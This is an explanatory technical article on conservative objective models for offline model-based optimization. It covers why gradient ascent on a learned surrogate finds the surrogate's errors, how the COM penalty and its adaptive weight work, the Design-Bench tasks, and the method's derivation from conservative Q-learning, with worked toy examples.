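# Conservative objective models: lowering a learned model's predictions where gradient ascent leads

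## What goes wrong when a design is optimized against a learned model?

A conservative objective model (COM) is a neural network that predicts how good a design is, trained with a penalty that lowers its predictions for designs an optimizer would otherwise choose by mistake. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for a common situation in engineering and biology, in which a team has test results for old designs and must choose a better one without running new tests. The designs can be DNA sequences, chemical formulas, robot bodies or chip configurations. The obvious approach is to train a model on the existing results and search for the design with the highest predicted score. Designs found this way often turn out far worse than the model predicts, and sometimes worse than any of the old designs.

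### Designing from a fixed dataset

In offline model-based optimization, a team has a dataset of N designs with their measured scores, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). It wants to find the design x with the highest true score f(x), the value a real test would return, without measuring anything further. In the more familiar online version, the team tests each proposal and feeds the result back into the model, so an error in the model wastes one test and is then corrected. In the offline version, there are no new measurements to correct the model's errors. Even projects that can afford several rounds of experiments eventually face the offline problem, as Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) point out in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, because the money for measurements runs out and somebody must still pick a final design.

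One example is the search for better superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. Physicists want that temperature to be as high as possible. A public dataset lists 21,263 known superconductors with their critical temperatures. A design is a list of 86 numbers, each giving the amount of one chemical element in the formula. The task is to find a design outside the dataset with a higher critical temperature.

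A fixed dataset of designs can lead to a design better than any it contains. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Design-Bench* that this is possible because many scores break into parts. For example, the score −x² − y² is highest at (0, 0), but a dataset might contain (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. With a model that has learned the additive structure, an optimizer can combine x = 0 from the first design with y = 0 from the second and reach (0, 0), which nobody has tested. The designs worth finding therefore tend to lie at the edge of the data or beyond it, and a method that never leaves the data will miss them.

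The standard recipe has two steps. The first is to train a surrogate, a model f̂ that predicts the true score of a design, by choosing its parameters to minimize the squared error on the dataset:

Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

A surrogate that has only this objective is an ordinary surrogate. The second step is gradient ascent, which starts from a design in the dataset and changes it in small steps in the direction that raises the prediction:

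x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇f̂(x_t)

Here η is the step size, and the design after T steps is the output. DNA letters are discrete, so Trabucco and his co-authors run the ascent on the letters' log-probabilities.

### Why the search finds the model's errors

The squared error is computed only on designs in the dataset, so it keeps the surrogate's predictions close to the true values only near those designs. Farther away, on what are called out-of-distribution inputs, the predictions depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

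Wrong predictions far from the data would do little harm if the team picked designs at random, since some would be too high and others too low. But the team picks the maximum. Write e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x) for the surrogate's error, let x̂ be the design with the highest prediction in the region searched, and let x* be the design with the highest true score there. Because f̂(x̂) is at least as large as f̂(x*), a line of algebra gives

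f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*)

The left side is what the team loses by trusting the surrogate. If the surrogate is about right at the best design, this loss is at most the overestimation (predicted score minus true score) at the design the search selected. Underestimating a mediocre design does no harm because the search won't select it, but overestimating one can be enough for the search to end there. The search can move in many directions to reach such an error, 86 for a superconductor and 5,126 in a benchmark task where the design is the set of weights of a robot's controller.

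*Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* (Kumar and Levine, 2019) also points out that valid designs often occupy a small part of the input space, as natural images do among all possible grids of pixels, and that a surrogate's output for an invalid input is arbitrary. Nobody knows the boundaries of the valid region, so the search can't simply be confined to it. *Design-Bench* sampled 3,200 designs at random for several of its tasks and found that they generally scored below the best design in the dataset. In one of the robot tasks, a small change to the angle of a single leg ruined the score.

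Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, show the failure with a one-dimensional example. The true score is a curve with two bumps, and they trained a small neural network on noisy measurements from only half of the range. Outside that half, the network's prediction keeps rising while the true score drops to zero.

### A toy problem

The same thing happens in an example simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the dataset has three designs, x = −1, 0 and 1, with scores equal to x. The true score is f(x) = x up to x = 1, then falls steeply as f(x) = 1 − 3(x − 1). Fitting a straight line by least squares gives the surrogate f̂(x) = x, which passes through all three points.

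Gradient ascent starts from the best design in the dataset, x = 1. The line has slope 1, so each step increases x by η, and after T steps x = 1 + ηT. With η = 0.05, the search reaches x = 3 after forty steps.

| Design x | Prediction | True score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 (end) | 3 | −5 | 8 |

Every step raises the prediction by 0.05 but lowers the true score by 0.15, a pattern called collapse. The final design is worse than the worst one in the dataset, which scored −1, and the team would have done better to keep x = 1.

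Holding back some measurements between −1 and 1 to check the line would not have revealed the problem, because the line would have matched them perfectly. The three measurements are also as consistent with a true score that keeps rising as with one that collapses. If f(x) were equal to x everywhere, x = 3 would score two points higher than x = 1. So a method that avoids the collapse does so because it prefers caution, and that preference will lead it to a worse design if the line is right.

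Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the wider pattern extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection on a proxy leads to a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Garrabrant had introduced this category in an online post in December 2017. The toy problem is their "change in regime" case, in which the relation holds up to a threshold and is different beyond it.

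### What earlier methods did

Most earlier methods for the offline problem left the surrogate unchanged and tried to keep the search near the data. Many, such as conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) by Brookes and colleagues, did so with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data.

CbAS first fits a generative model to the dataset's designs. It then draws new designs from an adjustable copy of that model, giving each a large weight if the surrogate rates it as likely to clear a score threshold and a small weight if the original model rates it as improbable. The method refits the copy to the weighted designs, raises the threshold and repeats. In the toy problem, a normal distribution fitted to the three data points makes the bad design, x = 3, about 400 times less likely than x = 1, which would count heavily against it.

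Brookes and colleagues tested the idea on fluorescent proteins. They used a statistical model of real measurements as the ground truth and trained the surrogates, which were single networks and ensembles of 5 and 20 networks, on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth. The three methods that searched without a prior (a fixed model of the training designs that constrains the search) went wrong, even though two of them accounted for the surrogate's uncertainty.

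Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks take a score as input and produce a design that should have that score. The search therefore runs over only the score and a short random vector, and the network has to learn which designs are valid to generate them.

The simpler remedy is to train an ensemble of surrogates from different random starts and maximize the lowest or the average of their predictions, in the hope that their predictions will differ where they are wrong. In the toy problem they would not differ, because only one straight line passes through the three points, so every surrogate would predict 3 at x = 3. Fannjiang and Listgarten retrain the surrogate as the search moves, giving more weight to the data points that the search currently favours. This would not help in the toy problem either, because the line already fits every point and reweighting them would not change it.

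In proposing COMs, Trabucco and colleagues argued that generative models are the weak part of these methods, because modelling all valid designs can be harder than predicting their scores, and such models often need fresh tuning for each domain. A penalty on the surrogate needs only one network, which kept the same architecture across all their tasks, and the search can remain plain gradient ascent. The penalty also directly targets the overestimation at the selected design, which is the source of the harm in the inequality above.

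### Design-Bench and its scoring

Such methods were hard to compare when each group chose its own tasks and scoring. Design-Bench provides eight shared tasks. Most of them leave the best designs out of the data given to the method, so that there are better designs left to find.

| Task | What a design is | Scored designs | Hidden from the method | Source of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | every sequence | top half | lookup table |
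| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence of 10 letters | every sequence | all but 50,000 | lookup table |
| ChEMBL | molecule, as up to 31 symbols | 1,093 | top half | random forest |
| NAS | neural network layout, 64 choices | 2,440 | top 30% | training the network |
| Superconductor | formula, 86 numbers | 21,263 | top 20% | random forest |
| Ant Morphology | robot body, 60 numbers | 25,009 | top 40% | simulator |
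| D'Kitty Morphology | robot body, 56 numbers | 25,009 | top 40% | simulator |
| Hopper Controller | 5,126 controller weights | 3,200 | none | simulator |

In the two TF Bind tasks, the score is how strongly a particular human protein binds to the DNA. The COM paper used an earlier set of seven tasks, five of which are among these eight. The other two were designing a fluorescent protein (GFP) and designing a 50-letter genetic sequence that affects how much protein a cell makes (UTR). The Design-Bench researchers later dropped GFP and UTR because the competing methods' scores were too close to tell apart.

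Each method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark gives their true scores only afterward. The 100th percentile score is the best of the 128 and the 50th percentile score is the median, both averaged over eight runs. To put the tasks on one scale, Trabucco and colleagues subtract the lowest score in the full dataset, including the hidden part, and divide by the range. A score of 1 matches the best design in that dataset, and a higher score beats it.

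The 100th percentile score depends only on the best of the 128 designs, so a method can score well with one lucky design and 127 collapsed ones, though its median would be low. Neither score measures how far the search moved. A method that returned the 128 best designs in its dataset unchanged would match the best visible design on the 100th percentile score.

The rules also forbid using the true score for tuning, which matters especially for gradient ascent. In the toy problem, the result depends on when the search stops, and the data don't show when that should be. Design-Bench fixed the number of steps for its gradient ascent baseline in advance, at 200, and left a better stopping criterion to future work.

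For the superconductor and ChEMBL tasks, the "true" score also comes from a learned model, since nobody can synthesize 128 new materials for every run of every method. The superconductor evaluator is a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its rankings correlate at about 0.92 with measurements held back from its training. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), lists such approximate evaluators among the weaknesses of scientific design benchmarks. Because a random forest's output is an average of scores from its training data, it can never fall below the lowest of those scores, and a formula that no chemist could make still receives a plausible critical temperature. This task therefore could not show a collapse as deep as the one in the toy problem, where the score fell below everything in the dataset.

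## How is a conservative objective model trained and used?

Trabucco and colleagues kept the gradient ascent search and changed how the model is trained. Their network learns from the same scored designs as an ordinary surrogate, but its loss has a second term, computed at the designs that gradient ascent on the current network would reach.

### The loss

Training chooses the network's weights to minimize

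½ · E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α · ( E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] )

E_D is an average over the designs in the dataset, and E_μ is an average over the penalized inputs, which are the designs that gradient ascent reaches from data points. The first term is the usual squared error. The difference in parentheses, called the gap, is how much higher the average prediction is at penalized inputs than at data points. The penalty weight α sets how strongly the gap is penalized relative to the squared error. The paper's pseudocode omits the factor ½, so α has to be twice as large there for the same effect. The difference of two averages comes from conservative Q-learning, an earlier method for learning decisions from recorded data.

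Lowering the first average brings down the predictions for designs where an unchecked search would end. The second average is included because, as Trabucco and colleagues point out, lowering the first alone can also cause systematic underestimation at data points. A network uses the same weights for every input, so training can easily lower some predictions by lowering all of them. A uniform drop would make the surrogate less accurate without changing the search, since gradient ascent depends only on how predictions differ between designs. Subtracting the second average prevents this, because a uniform drop lowers both averages equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

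The second average also pushes some predictions up. Suppose the network could set each prediction independently. At a data point with no penalized inputs nearby, the loss is ½(f̂ − y)² − αf̂, which is smallest at f̂ = y + α, slightly above the measured score. If the ascent reaches a design as often as it occurs in the dataset, the effects of the two averages cancel there and the best prediction is y. The net push is downward only where penalized inputs are more common than data.

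### One training step

Each update of the network takes four operations:

1. Draw a batch of designs x₀ and their scores y from the dataset. Trabucco's *design baselines* (2020), the code released for the method, draws 128 at a time.
2. From each x₀, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network as it stands. These steps change the design and leave the weights alone.
3. Compute the network's predictions at the starting designs and at the end points x₅₀, and from them the squared error and the gap.
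4. Change the weights to reduce the loss, with one step of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

Each update starts from data points and runs a new gradient ascent on the current network, so the penalized inputs change during training. If one update lowers the predictions in some direction, the next ascent may head in another direction where the predictions are still high, and the penalty then applies there. Every update needs about fifty extra gradient computations, which makes training slower.

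Only the last point of each ascent enters the loss. The 49 designs on the way to x₅₀ receive no direct penalty, but a network's predictions at nearby inputs tend to move together, so lowering the prediction at x₅₀ will usually lower the predictions along the path somewhat too.

The penalty has a simple reading when the steps are small. Each step then raises the prediction by about η‖∇f̂(x_t)‖², the step size times the squared slope. Every penalized input is the end of a path that began at a data point, so the gap is the average rise along these paths:

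gap ≈ E_D[ η Σ_t ‖∇f̂(x_t)‖² ]

In effect, the penalty discourages the surrogate from rising steeply along gradient ascent paths. It cannot fall much below zero, because a prediction that rises at every step does not end lower than it started.

This interpretation is wrong if the steps are too large, because the ascent then overshoots. Trabucco and colleagues found that with a large step size η, the predictions at the end points were no longer high, so penalizing those points would accomplish little. They chose the largest η for which the path still followed the slope of the network.

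### Does the update take the ascent into account?

The end point x₅₀ itself depends on the weights θ, because the ascent followed the network's slopes to get there. The derivative of the prediction at the end point therefore has two parts:

d f̂(x₅₀)/dθ = ∂f̂/∂θ (with x₅₀ held fixed) + ∇ₓf̂(x₅₀) · dx₅₀/dθ

The first part lowers the prediction at the point the ascent reached. The second part changes the weights so that the ascent would end at a different point with a lower prediction. Computing the second part requires differentiating through all fifty ascent steps.

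The published accounts do not agree on whether training differentiates through the gradient ascent steps. In *Conservative Objective Models* (2020), a workshop version of the paper, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues wrote that they used the complete derivative and "do not stop gradient flow" through the ascent. The 2021 paper does not address this in its description of the algorithm, and the gradient formula in its proof omits the term that passes through the ascent. The released code has an option called "lookahead_backprop", whose name suggests that users could choose either. The same choice comes up in training energy-based models, networks that learn to give real data lower values than samples found by following the network's own slope. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) shows that the full gradient is the usual one, which holds the samples fixed, plus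 a second term that passes through the sampling.

The choice probably matters less for a COM than it seems, because the method does not use a fixed α. The toy problem below illustrates this.

### Setting the penalty weight

If α is too small, the surrogate can still overestimate the designs that the search finds. If α is too large, the surrogate merely discriminates between data points and penalized inputs, as the workshop version describes it, assigning high values to the data and low values to everything else, and the search cannot leave the dataset. A team can't tune α by testing designs, and Trabucco and colleagues note that its effect depends strongly on the magnitude of the scores, so a value that works for one task may not work for another.

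They therefore fix the size of the gap and let α adjust. The training problem becomes

minimize ½ · E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²], subject to E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ

where the gap threshold τ is a number that they set by hand. In this form α is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating the constraint that training raises or lowers until the constraint just holds. In its simplest version the rule is

α ← max(0, α + 0.01 · (gap − τ))

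α grows when the gap is above τ, which strengthens the penalty, and shrinks when the gap is below τ. If an ordinary surrogate already satisfies the constraint, α goes to zero and the method becomes plain regression. The released code starts α at 0.1.

The threshold τ is easier to set than α because it is on the same scale for every task. Trabucco and colleagues normalize the scores in each dataset by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They set τ = 0.5 for all continuous tasks, which means the prediction may rise by half a standard deviation, on average, over fifty steps of ascent. For discrete tasks such as DNA sequences they set τ = 2.0, and they tried other values on one task of each kind. Without normalization, the same threshold would mean different things in different tasks. In the workshop version's data, the best visible design scored 3.15 in the protein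 fluorescence task and 1,361.6 in the robot controller task, so a rise of 0.5 would be about a sixth of the best score in the first and a negligible fraction of it in the second.

Normalization lets the same τ be used on different tasks, but it doesn't show which τ is correct, because that depends on the true score outside the data. The workshop version used τ = 0.05 on every task, while the later version used 0.5 for continuous tasks and 2 for discrete ones.

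### The final search

After training, the weights stay fixed and the search starts from the design with the highest measured score in the dataset. It takes the same 50 steps of gradient ascent with the same step size, and the last point is the proposed design. The benchmark requires 128 designs, so the code runs the ascent from each of the best data points instead of only one. *Conservative Objective Models For Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a conference poster by the same researchers, describes these starting points as the most promising designs in the training set.

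The search uses the same number of steps as training so that it ends at the kind of point the penalty targeted. It starts from the best data point, which is itself a training example, so training has repeatedly run fifty steps from that point and lowered the prediction where they ended. A search of two hundred steps would continue into regions where training had not lowered the predictions, and the surrogate there would be as unreliable as an ordinary one.

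The constraint does not guarantee that the search stays in a region where the surrogate is conservative, although Trabucco and colleagues conclude that matching the steps keeps it there. The constraint limits an average over all the data points, while the search starts only from the best ones. In the robot controller task, these are the best 128 of 3,200 designs, or 4%. If the prediction rose by ten standard deviations from each of those 128 and not at all from the rest, the average gap would be 0.4, still below the threshold of 0.5. This is unlikely, but the constraint alone would not prevent it.

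In the workshop version, the search ran for 500 steps, and a separate ensemble of eight ordinary networks then scored every design along the path. The method returned the design whose lowest score among the eight was highest. The eight networks had to differ in architecture. When they all used the same activation function (the nonlinear function applied inside each layer), their predictions kept rising along the path, and the method generally returned the last design, which was usually worse. The 2021 paper instead used a fixed 50 steps, and it reports that the results were quite stable when the number of steps varied.

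### Step sizes, discrete designs and the network

Trabucco and colleagues used one group of settings for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete tasks:

| Setting | Continuous tasks | Discrete tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent steps, in training and in the search | 50 | 50 |
| Step size η, for a design of d numbers | 0.05√d | 2.0√d |
| Gap threshold τ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Learning rate for α | 0.01 | 0.01 |
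| Passes through the dataset | 50 | 50 |

The factor √d in the step size comes from the ordinary gradient ascent baseline in Design-Bench. It makes sense here because the paper also normalizes each coordinate of the designs to a standard deviation of 1, so a typical design lies about √d from the average design. That distance is about 9 for a superconductor, which is described by 86 numbers, and about 72 for a robot controller, which is described by 5,126. The step sizes are 0.46 and 3.6, so for a slope of a given size, a step covers the same fraction of the spread of the data in both tasks.

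The code converts a DNA sequence into log-probabilities that gradient ascent can change smoothly. It first represents each position by a probability for each of the four letters, for example 0.7 for the actual letter and 0.1 for each of the other three. It then takes logarithms and subtracts the value for the first letter, A, from the other three. With these probabilities, a position that holds G becomes 0, 1.95 and 0, for C, G and T, and a sequence of eight letters becomes a list of 24 numbers. After the ascent, the code picks the letter with the highest value at each position.

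The ascent can move some distance through the 24 numbers without changing which letter ranks highest at any position, so its end point can stand for the same sequence as the data point where it started. The penalty still lowers the prediction there, although the sequence has a measured score. Many penalized inputs in discrete tasks may therefore represent known designs, which could be one reason these tasks needed a looser threshold. Trabucco and colleagues do not explain the difference in thresholds.

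The network has two hidden layers of 2,048 units each and outputs one number. Its activation function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.3. The paper gives Adam's learning rate as 0.001, but the example commands in the code use 0.0003 and the plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Because every task uses the same architecture, the network is very large for some datasets. In the robot controller task, it has about 14.7 million weights and at most 3,200 designs to learn from. Many different settings of the weights would fit so few designs equally well, and Trabucco and colleagues list overfitting on small datasets among the method's remaining problems.

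### The toy problem with a penalty

The penalty's effect can be worked out by hand in the toy problem, where the designs x = −1, 0 and 1 have scores equal to x. Without the penalty, forty ascent steps of size 0.05 on the line f̂(x) = x ended at x = 3, where the true score is −5. Suppose the surrogate is still a straight line, f̂(x) = wx + b, but is trained with the penalty. Training and search both use forty steps, to match the earlier example.

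On a line with slope w, each ascent step moves a design by 0.05w, so forty steps move it by 2w. The penalized inputs are the three data points shifted to the right by 2w, and the gap between the average predictions at the shifted and original points is w · 2w = 2w². The intercept b cancels out of the gap, so only the squared error determines b, and it keeps b at zero.

The squared-error term of the loss is ½ · ⅓ · [(w − 1)² + 0 + (w − 1)²] = (w − 1)²/3, and its derivative is ⅔(w − 1). For the penalty, treat the penalized inputs as fixed during each update. The shift 2w then counts as a constant, and the derivative of the penalty is 2αw. Training settles where the two derivatives cancel:

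⅔(w − 1) + 2αw = 0, which gives w = 1/(1 + 3α)

A larger α makes the line flatter, and the search from x = 1 ends sooner:

| α | Slope | Gap | Search ends at | Prediction there | True score there | Steps on the ordinary line to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | x = 3 | 3 | −5 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | x = 2 | 1 | −2 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | x = 1.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 | 10 |
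| 3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | x = 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 4 |

With α = 1/3, the slope is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. The search stops at x = 2, where the prediction is 1 and the true score is −2. That is better than −5, but each step on the flatter line covers half the distance of a step on the ordinary line, so stopping the ordinary search after twenty steps instead of forty would also have given x = 2. The ordinary surrogate predicts 2 for that design and the penalized one predicts 1, and both are far too high. The penalized line also fits the data worse, since it predicts 0.5 at x = 1, where the measured score is 1.

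The collapse is slower on the flatter line, but it still happens. If the search continued for eighty steps, it would reach x = 3, where the true score is −5.

The constrained form reaches the same line by adjusting α. With τ = 0.5 and α starting at 0.1, the slope is initially 0.77 and the gap is 1.18. The gap is above the threshold, so α rises until it reaches 1/3, where the gap is exactly 0.5. If the updates include the gradient through the ascent, the shift 2w no longer counts as a constant, so the derivative of the penalty doubles to 4αw and the slope becomes 1/(1 + 6α). The gap is still 2w², so the constraint still requires a slope of 0.5, and α settles at 1/6. In this example, including that gradient changes the multiplier but not the surrogate.

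A neural network can bend where a straight line can't, so the toy problem may not show what happens in practice. A network could follow the data up to x = 1 and stay level after that, fitting all three measurements exactly. A search from x = 1 would then stay there, with a true score of 1. But this surrogate would violate the constraint at τ = 0.5. Ascents from x = −1, 0 and 1 gain 2, 1 and 0, so the average gap is 1. The penalty applies to every rise that the ascent finds, including correct ones between data points. To satisfy the constraint, the network could also flatten the slope between the data points, or it could form a small peak at each one, so that every ascent stays close to where it began. The loss does not distinguish between these solutions, and which one a real network reaches depends on its architecture and training.

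### Comparison with adversarial training

Trabucco and colleagues compare their procedure to adversarial training, a way of making image classifiers more robust. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a classifier to give the wrong label. Adversarial training finds such images by gradient ascent on the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label them correctly. Both methods search for inputs where the current network fails and use them in the next update. In adversarial training the correct label is known, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. A COM has no target value for a penalized input, because the true score of an altered design is unknown and a small change can ruin a design, as with the leg angle in the robot task. It can only push its prediction down relative to the data. Trabucco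 and colleagues also doubt that the smoothness which robust classifiers aim for would be enough in design problems, because the true score may not be smooth. Adversarial training also usually sets an explicit limit on the size of the change, whereas a COM's ascent is limited only by the number of steps, the step size and the slope of the network.

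## What does the method take from conservative Q-learning?

The two averages in the COM loss come from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning to make decisions from previously collected data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL. Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine, who helped develop CQL, also developed COMs with Trabucco.

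### Learning to act from a fixed log

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to high rewards. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ just below 1.

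The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π after that. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)], where a′ comes from π

This is the Bellman equation. Q^π is unknown in advance, so a learning method trains a network Q to match the right-hand side, which it computes using the network's current predictions for the next state. This step is called a Bellman backup, and learning partly from the network's own predictions is called bootstrapping. The method then shifts the policy towards actions with high predictions and repeats both steps.

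In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot act while it learns. It has only a log of steps (s, a, r, s′) that another policy, the behaviour policy π_β, produced. The log might record the decisions of human drivers.

Value estimates can be wrong when the learned policy picks an action a′ that the log doesn't contain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this can happen even with a table that has one entry per state and action. The entry for an untried action never receives an update, so it keeps its random starting value. Suppose the log shows that two actions in the next state are worth 1 and 2, while the entry for a third, untried action starts at 5. A method that takes the maximum will use 5, and every state that leads there will then look better than it is. An agent that could act would try the third action and correct the entry. A neural network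 instead extrapolates to untried actions, but its estimates can be just as wrong, and nothing in the log corrects them.

The errors can become enormous because each backup builds on earlier ones. Kumar and his co-authors compared predicted with actual policy values on a simulated one-legged robot. On one of the logs, the common safeguard of training two Q-networks and using the lower prediction overestimated the policy's value by about 26 trillion. With twenty networks the overestimate was still 885,000. CQL underestimated the value by 7.5.

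### The two objectives and what they guarantee

CQL adds a penalty to the usual squared error. Its simpler, one-sided objective only lowers values:

½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α · E_μ[Q(s, a)]

The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. E_μ averages over states from the log and actions from a chosen distribution μ(a|s), typically one close to the learned policy. The states come from the log because the backups may evaluate the Q-function at unseen actions but never at unseen states.

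The two-sided objective also raises values on the logged actions:

½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)])

With the surrogate in place of Q and the measured score in place of the target, this is the COM loss.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for each objective. Let Sum[g] stand for the expected discounted sum of a quantity g over the current step and all later ones. Theorem 3.1 covers the one-sided objective. If μ only uses actions that occur in the log, then with high probability, for every logged state and every action,

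Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a) − α · Sum[μ/π_β](s, a) + Sum[ε](s, a)

Here Q̂ is the learned function, and ε allows for the finite size of the log. This allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of times an action appears in the log. If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh ε, every learned value lies at or below the true one.

Theorem 3.2 covers the two-sided objective when μ is the policy π itself. It bounds V(s), the average of Q over the actions the policy would take in state s:

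V̂(s) ≤ V^π(s) − α · Sum[χ²(π‖π_β)](s) + Sum[ε](s)

χ²(π‖π_β) is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices are from the log's. It equals Σ_a (π − π_β)²/π_β, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Only the average is bounded here, so single actions can still have values that are too high. In exchange, the bound is tighter. On three logs from the one-legged robot, the one-sided objective gave policy values that were 151, 23 and 157 too low, while the two-sided version that the researchers used in practice was 43, 11 and 7 too low.

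The actions whose values training raises must be the logged ones. Kumar and his co-authors show this by replacing E_D in the penalty with an average over a distribution ν. If ν differs from π_β, the penalty raises the value of the policy that mixes ν and π_β evenly, so the lower bound fails.

These theorems assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. The researchers extend the result to linear models and, under an approximation that treats a very wide network as nearly linear, to neural networks trained in small steps. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks open.

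### The penalty on a table of scores

Without bootstrapping, the mathematics takes a few lines. Suppose there are finitely many designs, each with its own entry f̂(x) in a table. Let D(x) be the share of the dataset at design x, μ(x) the share of penalized inputs there, and y(x) the measured score. The COM loss is then

½ · Σₓ D(x)(f̂(x) − y(x))² + α · Σₓ (μ(x) − D(x)) f̂(x)

Each entry appears in its own terms only, so its best value comes from setting one derivative to zero:

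D(x)(f̂(x) − y(x)) + α(μ(x) − D(x)) = 0

f̂(x) = y(x) − α · (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

This puts the downward and upward pushes of the COM loss into one formula, with a rise of at most α. The average prediction over the dataset stays the same. The average over the penalized inputs falls by

α · Σₓ μ(x)(μ(x)/D(x) − 1) = α · χ²(μ‖D)

which is the term in Theorem 3.2 for a single step. For example, take three designs and α = 0.5:

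| Design | Share of data D | Share of penalized inputs μ | Measured score | Prediction, α = 0.5 | Prediction, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average prediction over the data is 1.75 with or without the penalty. At α = 0.5, the average over penalized inputs falls from 2.75 to 2, a drop of 0.75, which is α times the divergence of 1.5. Design C is the best of the three, but its prediction only ties with B's at α = 0.5 and is the lowest at α = 1. The penalty lowers C's prediction because the search favours C, whether or not C's high score is an error.

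The average prediction under μ is therefore the average measured score under μ minus α · χ²(μ‖D). In this setting, a search that maximizes the penalized prediction also maximizes the measured score minus a penalty for moving away from the data. Kumar and his co-authors prove the equivalent result for CQL. The policy that maximizes CQL's values also maximizes the return estimated from the logged data minus α/(1 − γ) times the policy's average divergence from the behaviour policy.

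### Where there are no data

The formula divides by D(x), so it fails for a design that isn't in the dataset. The loss for such a design has no squared error, only the term α · μ(x) · f̂(x). If the search reaches the design, the loss keeps falling as the prediction goes to minus infinity. If the search never reaches it, the loss doesn't depend on the prediction.

CQL's theorems exclude this case by assuming that μ uses only actions in the log. The derivation also gives every action some probability in the log, and the researchers note that a program can clamp out-of-range values. Robot actions are continuous, so the assumption rarely holds for CQL either.

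In a COM, D(x) is zero at nearly every penalized input, because when designs are lists of real numbers, fifty steps of ascent almost never end exactly on another data point. The predictions still stay finite. Because the network's weights are shared, lowering the prediction at a penalized input also changes the predictions at nearby data points, where the squared error penalizes the change. How far a prediction drops therefore depends on how smooth the network is rather than on the ratio μ/D. The COM theorem has to spread each data point over a small region around it before CQL's argument can apply.

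The gap threshold τ also limits how far the predictions drop. In a tabular model, a finite decrease at the penalized inputs brings the gap down to τ without increasing the squared error, and α then falls to zero.

### From policies to gradient ascent

Trabucco and colleagues state the correspondence in their proof, where they substitute the starting design x₀ for the state and the end point of the ascent x_T for the action, and then reuse CQL's theorem for linear models. The rest of the correspondence follows:

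| Conservative Q-learning | Conservative objective model |
|---|---|
| state s | starting design x₀ |
| action a | end point of the ascent, x_T |
| learned policy π | the gradient ascent procedure |
| behaviour policy π_β | small random changes to x₀ (in the proof) |
| Q(s, a) | surrogate prediction f̂(x_T) |
| Bellman target | measured score y |

The match is inexact because a Q-function takes both the state and the action as input, while the surrogate takes only the end point of the ascent. In tabular CQL, lowering an action's value in one state does not change its value in other states. In a COM, all starting designs share one set of predictions, so if an ascent from one data point ends near another, training can lower the prediction there too. CQL's Theorem 3.2 gives a separate bound for each state, but the COM theorem bounds only an average over all starting designs.

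A COM also has no Bellman backup. Its targets are measured scores, which stay fixed, so an error at one design never becomes part of another design's target. This removes the mechanism behind the 26 trillion and keeps the penalty from accumulating. If the penalty lowers a value by 1 at every step, CQL's total underestimate is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, while a COM's is 1.

The task is also simpler. A policy must choose well in many states and may reach states that are missing from the log, whereas a design method makes only one decision, which design to propose. The remaining danger, as in the opening example, is that the search selects a design because its prediction is too high.

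The two methods choose their penalized points differently. In its main form, CQL picks the μ that makes the average value as high as possible, with a bonus for spreading the probability over many actions. The solution gives each action a weight proportional to exp(Q), and the first average in the penalty becomes

log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

This is a smooth version of the maximum. For the three actions worth 1, 2 and 5, it equals 5.07, and 94% of the weight is on the untried action. A program can compute the sum exactly when there are a few discrete actions, such as the buttons in a video game, but it has to estimate the sum from samples when actions are continuous. These estimates become noisy when an action has many components.

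A variant of CQL weights actions by the previous policy instead, which avoids much of this noise. On a task where a 24-joint robot hand manipulates a pen, the variant scored 55.8 and the main version scored 37.5. But in a medium-sized maze, the variant scored 4.6 and the main version scored 61.2. The choice of penalized points can therefore greatly affect performance.

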